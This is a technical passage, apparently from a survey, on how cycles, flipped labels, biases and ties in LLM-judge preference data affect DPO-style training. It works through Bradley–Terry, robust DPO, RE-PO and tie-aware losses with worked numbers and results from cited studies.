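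Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For Llama's fluency judgments, 67% of documents did. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle makes up less than 2% of a document's triples. The typical document had no cyclic triples or one, but the worst had 17 for one judge, more than guessing would produce on average.

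Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher rate for Qwen2.5-Max, 68%, because they count responses instead of triples. They had the judge compare each pair in both orders and treated conflicting verdicts as a tie. A response counts as non-transitive if it belongs to a group of three or more in which chains of wins and ties lead from every member to every other, unless all the members tie. Their tests used seven responses per question. If the judge ranks all seven consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven count, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. Responses A, B and C also all count if A beats B and C ties with both, which is not a cycle of preferences.

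*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reviews work showing that cycles, like position bias, concentrate on close pairs. It cites SAGE, a 2025 evaluation of judges' consistency, in which even top models failed on roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

### Treating cycles as errors

Some methods treat a cycle as a mistake and remove it. *Who can we trust?* describes two of these, LLM-RankFusion and TrustJudge, which combine verdicts or probabilities to make judges more consistent. Yu and colleagues filter the data instead. Within each cyclic group, they rank the responses by number of wins, treating equal totals as ties, and discard every verdict that disagrees with the ranking. This removed about 20% of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts.

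They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to act as a judge, once on all the verdicts and once on the filtered ones. Averaged over five training sets and five test sets, filtering lowered the share of non-transitive responses from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data had no comparable effect. Agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, and correlation with human rankings of models only from 0.96 to 0.97.

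The filter therefore made the judge much more consistent but hardly more accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some of the gain in consistency may come from reduced position bias. When the judge gives conflicting verdicts on the same two answers shown in different orders, at most one verdict can match the ranking, so the filter discards at least one. Because Yu and colleagues trained a judge, their experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a policy trained with DPO.

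Filtering can even distort data from a judge with no underlying cycle. Suppose the Bradley–Terry judge with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 gives one verdict per pair, and a filter discards all three verdicts whenever they form a cycle. Yu and colleagues' rule would also discard an isolated cycle of three, since each response has one win. The log-odds in the remaining data are 1.08, 2.26 and 4.00. The first two no longer add up to the third, so the data no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, even though the filter has removed every visible cycle.

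### Several criteria and a policy that no other beats

The opposing view is that a cycle can be a real feature of the judge's preferences. Yu and colleagues themselves give an example with three criteria:

| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

If the judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time, even though each verdict applies the rule correctly. A judge that followed this rule 60% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would produce exactly the 0.8 cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found that such cycles were widespread when majority votes over benchmark metrics, such as accuracy and running time, decided which of two models was better, though that finding did not involve AI judges. Adding up scores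 on the criteria would avoid the cycle, but someone would have to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

Preserving a cycle requires a general preference model, which takes both responses together instead of subtracting one score from another. One simple version places each response on a circle and makes the log-odds that one response beats another proportional to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With A, B and C spaced 120 degrees apart and a proportionality constant of 1.6, each response beats the next with probability 0.8. Such a model no longer determines which response is best, so training needs a different goal.

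Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe one, Nash learning from human feedback, which they credit to Munos and colleagues. It looks for a policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$P(\pi^*\text{ beats }\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

where each policy writes one response and the preference model gives the chance that the first wins. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference.

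In the 0.8 cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 80% of the time to one that always writes C. Always writing B loses equally often to always writing A, as does always writing C to always writing B. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons with any opponent, and it is the only policy that no other policy beats. This is the Nash policy. The Bradley–Terry fit with equal counts leads to the same policy if the reference policy is uniform. But when the developer compares A and B eight times as often as the other pairs, the policy trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ almost always writes A, and always writing C beats it about 80% of the time. The Nash policy stays the same, provided the preference model has learned all three probabilities correctly.

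The two objectives can also give different results when the counts are equal. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6. The average win rates are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first. The Nash policy produces C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. A's large margin over B raises its average but doesn't help it against C. Which result is better depends on whether the developer wants the highest average win rate or a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time.

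The Nash objective doesn't recover the size of the gaps between scores either. Without a KL penalty, if one response beats every other, the Nash policy always produces that response, even if it wins narrowly. For example, it would always produce A whether responses A, B and C scored 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 2.9 and 0.

### Testing the two views

If several criteria cause a judge's cycles, its preferences should violate transitivity by more than random error can explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the win probabilities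 fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then estimated the shortfall expected from a single ordering with random noise. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it remained significant when they held the wording and order of presentation fixed.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, in which the model draws one ordering for each comparison and follows it with some noise. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Several orderings need not mean several legitimate criteria, because they also appeared on questions of fact. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's judgments of city populations took the equivalent of almost five orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which is confusion about Denver rather than a second way of valuing cities. Gemma 4's judgments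 took only one ordering for both factual tasks and for the moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several orderings.

A mixture of orderings can't explain every cycle. Any consistent ordering satisfies at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. In the cycle where each has probability 0.8, they add up to 2.4. A cycle that strong would require a judge that combines criteria within a single comparison, as in the example with rigour, vividness and richness, or one that makes a different systematic error on each pair.

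The evidence from real responses mostly suggests that cycles arise when the answers are nearly equal. In Xu and colleagues' test on similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for only 1 of the 217 instructions where they stayed the same after the answers were reordered, compared with 67 of the other 588. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the 67, since preferences also flip more easily when the answers are nearly equal. But a judge with strong, conflicting criteria should produce cycles that persist after reordering, and GPT-4-Turbo produced almost none.

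If cycles were mostly errors, removing them should make the verdicts agree better with people, but the evidence for this is weak. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to eliminate the cycles, then compared the resulting rankings of the eight summarization systems with human rankings. Agreement did not change for two judges, rose for one, and fell for another. The rise and the fall were each equivalent to one pair of systems swapping places. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

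In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) argue on different grounds that judges' cycles are not ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters decide which of two households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share of cyclic triples falls like $1/n^2$ as the number of items $n$ grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. In their data the share stayed roughly constant. However, they varied $n$ by taking random subsets of a fixed pool, and a random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the pool, so the share would have stayed roughly constant for a Bradley–Terry judge too.

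Repeating the comparisons would be more informative if the judge's verdicts vary. Suppose a developer collects 20 rounds of verdicts on the same three responses. The Bradley–Terry judge in the running example would produce about one cycle, equally likely to run in either direction. The judge with the 0.8 preferences would produce about ten, nearly all in the same direction. A consistent direction would rule out random error around a single set of scores, but the developer would still have to read the responses to tell whether it came from a conflict between criteria or a repeated mistake.

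## Wrong and biased labels

"Noise" in preference data can mean three different things. Upsets are wins for the lower-scoring response. They become rarer as the score gap grows, so their frequency can be used to estimate the gap. Flips reverse labels at the same rate for every pair, for instance because a script misreads one verdict in ten, and they make the gap harder to estimate. A bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as the first position, length, a certain style or the judge's own output. It can replace the quality scores with a different set that fits the data just as well.

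### Flips at a fixed rate

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels come out reversed, whatever the two responses are. If the true gap is $\Delta$, the higher-scoring response wins with probability

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Taking the log-odds of $q$ then gives a gap that is too small. With 10% flips:

| True gap | True win probability | Observed win probability | Apparent gap |
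|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 |

If 10% of labels are flipped, no response can win more than 90% of the time, so no pair can appear more than $\log 9$, or about 2.2, apart in log-odds. With 30% flips, the limit is 0.85. If the pipeline randomizes the order of responses, a judge that ignores the content and picks the first response in 20% of comparisons has the same effect as 10% flips, because those picks favour each response equally often.

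The flips preserve the order of the responses, since every win probability stays on the same side of one half. But they shrink wide reward gaps much more than narrow ones, so no choice of $\beta$ can restore the original gaps. The gaps also stop adding up. Gaps of 0.78 and 1.42 should sum to 2.20, but the combined gap is 1.83, so even data from a perfect Bradley–Terry judge no longer fit the model after the flips. IPO is less affected in theory. Its optimum depends on average win rates, and flips move every win rate towards one half by the same fraction, so a smaller $\tau$ compensates exactly.

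When labels record only which response scored higher, flipping some of them doesn't recover the size of the score gaps. If 10% of the labels for each pair flip, the log-odds favoring the higher-scoring response are 2.2 whether the scores were 0.2 or 20 apart. For the three responses in the running example, the best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons puts A 1.63 above B and B 1.63 above C. The flips give DPO a finite optimum, which it lacked without them, but the flip rate determines the size of the fitted gaps, and the gaps are equal because the labels depend only on the order of the scores.

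### A flip or a close call

Suppose 1,000 pairs have the same score gap, and the higher-scoring response wins 685 of them. This could result from a gap of 0.78 with no flips, a gap of 1 with 10% flips, or an unlimited gap with 31.5% flips. Overlapping comparisons can show which explanation is right if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the flip rate is the same everywhere. For example, the first three observed win probabilities in the table give gaps that add up correctly only if the flip rate is 10%. With one label per pair, a developer has no win rate for any pair and must assume that some group of pairs is alike to estimate one.

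Even knowing every true gap would not be enough to separate flipped labels from correct ones. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that when flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible guess about whether a single label is flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$. This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 4.7% for a gap of 3, the same as the upset rates, because the best guess is to treat every upset as a flip. Every flip among $n$ pairs can be recovered if all the gaps are somewhat larger than $\log n$, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs, but not if a fixed share of the gaps stay below some constant. Luo and colleagues also note that only pairs with small gaps identify the scale. In the table, a gap of 6 is already hard to tell from an infinite one.

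DPO has no term for flipped labels, so it treats them as genuine upsets, where the response that usually loses was actually preferred. Its gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Once the policy has learned a gap of 3 from similar pairs, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO tends to make its strongest updates on mislabelled pairs. Strong updates are appropriate for genuine upsets because they stop the gap from growing past the true log-odds.

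### Label smoothing and robust DPO

The simplest correction, label smoothing, gives some weight to the opposite label:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d).$$

Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It keeps the gap from growing without limit, because the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-d)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $d=2.2$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and then changes sign. If the labels contain no upsets or flips, the loss gives every pair a gap of 2.2, a default scale much like IPO's. Flips already in the labels shrink the gaps, and the loss then shrinks them further.

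Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the recorded label's loss counts 1.125 times and the opposite label's counts −0.125 times. Averaged over the random flips, the result equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Here are the gaps that minimise each loss when 10% of labels flip and there are enough verdicts on every pair:

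| True gap | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3 |
| Higher score always wins | 2.20 | 1.52 | Infinite |

Robust DPO recovers the information that the labels contained before the flips, including the scale of the scores if they contained it. If the labels instead followed the sign of the score gap, the optimal learned gap is again infinite, which causes the same problems as before.

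The method needs the flip rate as an input, and its estimates of wide gaps are sensitive to that rate. Suppose a response wins 86.2% of the time, as in the table's third row. The estimated gap is 2.2 if we assume 5% flips, 3 at 10%, 4.5 at 13%, and infinite at 14%. The correction also works only on average. The gradient weight on a single pair is $\sigma(-d)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which never falls below 0.125 at 10% flips. If each pair has only one label, no opposing label offsets this gradient, so a flexible policy keeps widening the gap whether the label is right or wrong, and the loss falls without limit.

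Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by bounding the policy's parameters and assuming that the data cover the relevant features. Under those conditions, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied both the original labels and the final reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. The reward was by then close to its maximum, so the experiment shows that the direction of the preference survived but gives little evidence about the sizes of the gaps.

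### Estimating each label's reliability

*RE-PO* tries to work out which labels are wrong while it trains the policy. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite one otherwise. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each label is correct, given the policy's current prediction $p=\sigma(d)$:

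$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

The second updates the policy with the loss $-w\log\sigma(d)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$ and moves $\eta_k$ towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels.

The log-odds of $w$ are $d+\log(\eta_k/(1-\eta_k))$, and the second term is 2.2 when $\eta_k=0.9$. At the start of training $d$ is zero, so $w$ is 0.9 for every pair and the method is the same as label smoothing. If the policy later favours the rejected response by 1 ($d=-1$), $w$ is still 0.77, and the label probably comes from a close comparison. At $d=-3$, $w$ falls to 0.31. The gradient still pushes towards the recorded label, but its weight, $w-\sigma(d)$, is only 0.26, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

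This works only if the policy's gaps are right. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true reliability if the policy's predicted probabilities match the true preferences. If the policy shares the judge's mistakes, the wrong labels will look reliable. When Cao and colleagues randomly flipped labels in copies of UltraFeedback, the estimates closely followed the actual reliability, but their model assumes this kind of error.

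On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, *RE-PO* raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3%, and robust DPO 28.1% and 37.3%. The gain for Mistral depended on the starting value of $\eta$, since 0.9 gave the 35.5% but 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave about 31%. The training sets did not identify annotators, so each dataset had only one $\eta$. The labels for Llama came from the reward model ArmoRM. A reward model doesn't select the wrong response by accident, as a person might, so a low $w$ for its labels means that the policy disagrees with it, and either may be wrong. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, the method raised the same win rate for Llama from 36.7% to 41.1%.

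A later test was less favourable to *RE-PO*. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. *RE-PO* won an average of 49.2% of comparisons, and the paper's own method, also called PLC-DPO, won 60.5%. PLC-DPO uses the policy's current gaps to mix the ordinary loss with a reversed loss and a third loss that discourages any gap.

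Luo and colleagues then flipped some of the labels on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on them. They gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. Their own method, RW-DPO, keeps full weight on labels the policy agrees with and lowers it only where the policy contradicts the label strongly. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a Skywork reward model:

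| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as expected if it shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO on clean labels, but finding the flips can't be the main reason. At least half of the labels RW-DPO treated as suspect had not been flipped, and it caught only about 30% of those that had. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, although Cho and colleagues report better discrimination in their own tests. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%, so much of the benefit probably comes from restraining the updates in general.

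### How often AI judges err

Real judges flip labels more often on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority, but the median was about 5%. The verdict never changed on roughly a third of the questions, while each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of verdicts differed. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some of this is position bias. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of questions.

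Swapping the order of the two responses changes many more verdicts on harder material. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found an average inconsistency of 31.4% across eight judges, and 24.4% for the best judge, on responses that contain advertising. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports an inconsistency of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another.

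A developer can detect inconsistent labels by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this check misses pairs that the judge gets wrong both times. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) measures both kinds of error by asking judges which of two passages is more relevant to a query and comparing their answers with human grades. A Gemma model was right in both orders for 50% of pairs, changed its verdict for 44% and was wrong in both orders for 6%. A Llama model's figures were 58%, 32% and 10%. If the inconsistent pairs were dropped, about 11% of Gemma's remaining labels and 15% of Llama's would still be wrong. The judges' confidence would not help to find these labels, since Gemma's averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong.

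A judge's position bias can also vary from one test to another. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response, GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly favoured it at all. But GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in Yagubyan's test, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found almost no position effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 on short factual answers. So a correction measured on one task may be wrong for another.

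Whether an inconsistent verdict matters depends on how far apart the two texts are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested six judges on texts that people had already rated. On school reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter. Bradley–Terry predicts changes on close pairs, and they average out, but errors on distant pairs compress the recovered scale, as flipped labels do. A single error rate for a judge combines the two. Across the judges and datasets, the correlation with how well a judge's ranking matched the human one was 0.90 for consistency on distant pairs and only 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

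### Bias that looks like quality

A bias towards some feature of the text can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose each response has a quality $\theta$ and a feature $x$, such as 1 for an elaborate style and 0 for a terse one, and the judge's log-odds are

$$(\theta_1+c\,x_1)-(\theta_2+c\,x_2).$$

The fitted score is then $\theta+cx$. In the running example, if only B is elaborate and $c$ is 1.8, B's score rises from 2 to 3.8 and it beats A, whose score is 3, about 69% of the time. More comparisons make the estimate of 3.8 more precise, but they can't show that 1.8 of it comes from style, because for any $\delta$, adding $\delta x$ to $\theta$ and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every win probability unchanged. When Xu and colleagues collected up to 26 times as many comparisons, the data still contained no information about $c$. Position bias is easier to measure, since the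 same two responses can appear in both orders.

Some statistical corrections appear to separate style from quality, but they assume that the two are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of correction on sets of 30 answers that they had constructed to meet that assumption. GPT-4o-mini's scores identified 56% of the five best answers before correction and 76% after. GPT-5.1 identified all five without correction. On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the same kind of correction lowered the share identified from 52% to 43%.

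Separating a judge's bias from real differences in quality takes extra information. One source is trusted labels. Another is to have the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so the win rate measures the bias directly. This works for a style that a developer can add or remove, but measuring a judge's bias toward its own output would require rewriting a response so that only its authorship changed, and it is hard to see how to do that.

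### Calibration and the choice of pairs

Developers can also check a judge's probabilities against human choices. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs for which it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other value. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show why this isn't enough. Let $q$ be the judge's win probability for a pair, $p$ the human one, and $X$ the difference between the two responses' features. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts learns the human reward only if

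$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,X\big]=0,$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the training set. Calibration makes the errors $q-p$ cancel among pairs with the same $q$, but it doesn't make them cancel after multiplication by $X$. And if the developer changes the mix of pairs, errors that did cancel may no longer do so.

Suppose a reward has a single feature whose true weight is 1. Half of the pairs differ by 0.41 on this feature and half by 1.39, so people choose the response with more of it 60% or 80% of the time. The judge gives 70% for both kinds, which is calibrated because it matches the average over all pairs. A reward model fitted to this judge learns a weight of 0.74. If the developer collects more of the close pairs, which differ by 0.41, until they make up 90% of the data, the learned weight rises to 1.37. The change in selection alone turns an underestimate into an overestimate,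 since the judge is the same. Active learning changes the mix deliberately by picking the pairs that seem most informative, and filtering on the score margin changes it too.

Du and colleagues propose estimating both the human reward and the judge's deviation from it, using some human labels and choosing pairs on which the two have distinguishable effects. They tested this on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts at a time. They measured regret, the loss from using the learned reward to choose a policy, against a reward fitted to separate human data. Their method had 29.1% lower regret than an otherwise identical one that ignored the judge's deviation when choosing pairs. Selecting pairs by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, gave nearly three times the regret of random selection, and more than the model had before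 any new labels.

The method barely improved predictions of individual human choices, from 58.21% to 58.27%. It also needs earlier data to learn how the judge deviates. In a simulation, the design that ignored the deviation did better when there was little earlier data, and the new design did better only once the earlier sample was about twice the size of the current one.

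## Ties and graded verdicts

Judges sometimes decline to pick a winner, and two responses rated on a coarse scale often get the same score. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found that 17.0% of the 383,000 response pairs in UltraFeedback had identical GPT-4 scores, and Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, report about the same figure. Both counts leave out near-ties, such as an 8.5 against an 8.25. Of the DPO pairs that Tunstall and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, 12.1% are ties, but each still has one response marked "chosen". In one such pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5 and give the same facts in a different order. In Chatbot Arena, 29.4% of human votes are ties.

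### What a tie can mean

A tie may mean that the two responses are equally good, like the answers about de Valois. They may also differ by less than the judge can express, as when a judge that rates in whole points gives both a 7. They may have opposite strengths that cancel out in the judge's overall view, such as one being more accurate and the other clearer. Or the judge may not have decided. Some pipelines record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of presentation, and a judge that can't follow either of two proofs may also call them equal.

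A tie usually suggests that the score gap is small. If the tie occurs because two criteria cancel out, the gap is small only under the judge's current weighting, and a developer who gives more weight to accuracy would find a large gap. A refusal to decide gives almost no information about the gap.

Ties can restore some of the information about score gaps that hard labels lose. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C give the same hard labels as 3, 2.9 and 0, or 3, 0.1 and 0. If the judge instead records a tie whenever two scores are within half a point, A ties with B in the second set and B ties with C in the third, so the three sets of scores produce different labels.

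Ties need not be transitive, even for a judge with one consistent set of scores. Under the same half-point rule, if three responses score 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Xu, Ruis and colleagues counted this pattern as non-transitive, but a judge with limited resolution should produce it.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

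Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 by adding a threshold of perception, $\alpha$. The judge perceives the true gap $\Delta$ plus logistic noise and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than $\alpha$ in either direction. This gives

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{loss})=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),$$

and a tie takes the remaining probability. When $\alpha=0$, ties disappear and the model is Bradley–Terry.

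Davidson's model of 1970 has a different starting point. It keeps the ratio of wins to losses at $e^{\Delta}$, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(\text{win}).$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The table uses $\alpha=0.5$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu=0.32$ for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie equally often in both:

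| Gap | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.62, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.57, 0.22, 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.996, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.966, 0.031, 0.002 |

A single tie is weak evidence of a small gap in either model. A tie is 2.3 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2 under Rao–Kupper, and only 1.4 times as likely under Davidson.

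The models differ most at wide gaps, where ties become rare much faster under Rao–Kupper. At a gap of 6, the better response has a 78% chance of winning all 100 verdicts if the judge must pick a winner. If the judge may declare ties, the chance is 67% under Rao–Kupper but only 3% under Davidson. A developer would therefore have to check which model describes the judge before relying on ties to measure wide gaps.

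### Dropping, forcing and coin flips

Most pipelines never model ties. They drop the pair, force a choice or pick a winner at random. If the judge gives many verdicts on each pair, we can calculate what each treatment does to true gaps of 1, 2 and 3, using the same two models:

| Treatment | Apparent gaps under Rao–Kupper | Apparent gaps under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.23, 2.38, 3.45 | 1, 2, 3 |
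| Flip a coin | 0.94, 1.91, 2.89 | 0.75, 1.48, 2.17 |

Under the Davidson model, dropping ties does not distort the estimated gaps in quality between responses, because the ratio of wins to losses already follows Bradley–Terry. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties widens the gaps, because it removes many comparisons that the weaker response nearly won. Breaking ties by coin flip narrows the gaps in both models.

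The effect of forcing a choice depends on how the judge breaks ties. If a Rao–Kupper judge picks whichever response seemed even slightly better, the win probability is exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$ and the fitted scores preserve the true gaps. If it gives every tie to the response with a summary table, the log-odds for that response are $\Delta+0.5$, and the fitted scores include a bonus for tables that looks like quality.

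When each pair has only one label, there is no win rate to distort, but a forced or random label on a tie still trains DPO to prefer one of two responses it should rate about equally. Dropping the pair avoids that mistake but also removes the evidence that the gap in quality is small. Developers commonly accept this loss. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and those of Qwen2 kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

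A tie label also doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, which Nath and colleagues use in training. When two responses have equal ratings, their method switches off the comparison between them. If both ratings are high, training only raises the probability of the response listed as preferred, and if both are low, it only lowers the probability of the other. This requires the original ratings, not just the tie label.

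### Tie-aware DPO

Both tie models depend only on the gap between two scores, so the normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels just as it does in DPO. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $\Delta$ with $d$, the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, and fit the result by maximum likelihood. For the Rao–Kupper version, the losses on a win and on a tie are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{win}}=-\log\sigma(d-\alpha),$$

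$$\mathcal L_{\text{tie}}=-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-d-\alpha)-\log(e^{2\alpha}-1).$$

The Davidson version uses the negative logarithms of the Davidson model's probabilities in the same way. In both versions, the loss on a tie is lowest at $d=0$, so training pulls the two implicit rewards together. This keeps the ratio of the responses' probabilities close to its value under the reference policy, rather than making the responses equally probable.

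Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. Suppose the policy has mistakenly learned a gap of 3 between two tied responses. The Rao–Kupper gradient pushes this gap towards zero with a weight of 0.85, and the Davidson gradient with a weight of 0.32. If the pair's arbitrary label agrees with the mistake, ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap with a weight of 0.05.

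Neither version limits the gap for a pair that always has a winner. When labels come from fixed scores, ties therefore determine only the small gaps, and the size of the wide ones depends on when training stops.

### What happened when ties went into training

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization, using ties they constructed. For Chinese–English translation, a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the combined data were ties. When they used the tied pairs in ordinary DPO, they labeled the translation with the slightly higher score as chosen.

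People made the comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model once with DPO, then for each post treated the pair with the smallest implicit-reward gap as a tie. These ties made up 15.3% of the data. The reward model PairRM then compared new summaries with 256 written by people.

The table gives each method's best translation score, with the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy at which it occurred, and the summary win rate from the run with a KL nearest 10:

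| Training | BLEURT | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 | 18.2 | 57.8% | 7.6 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
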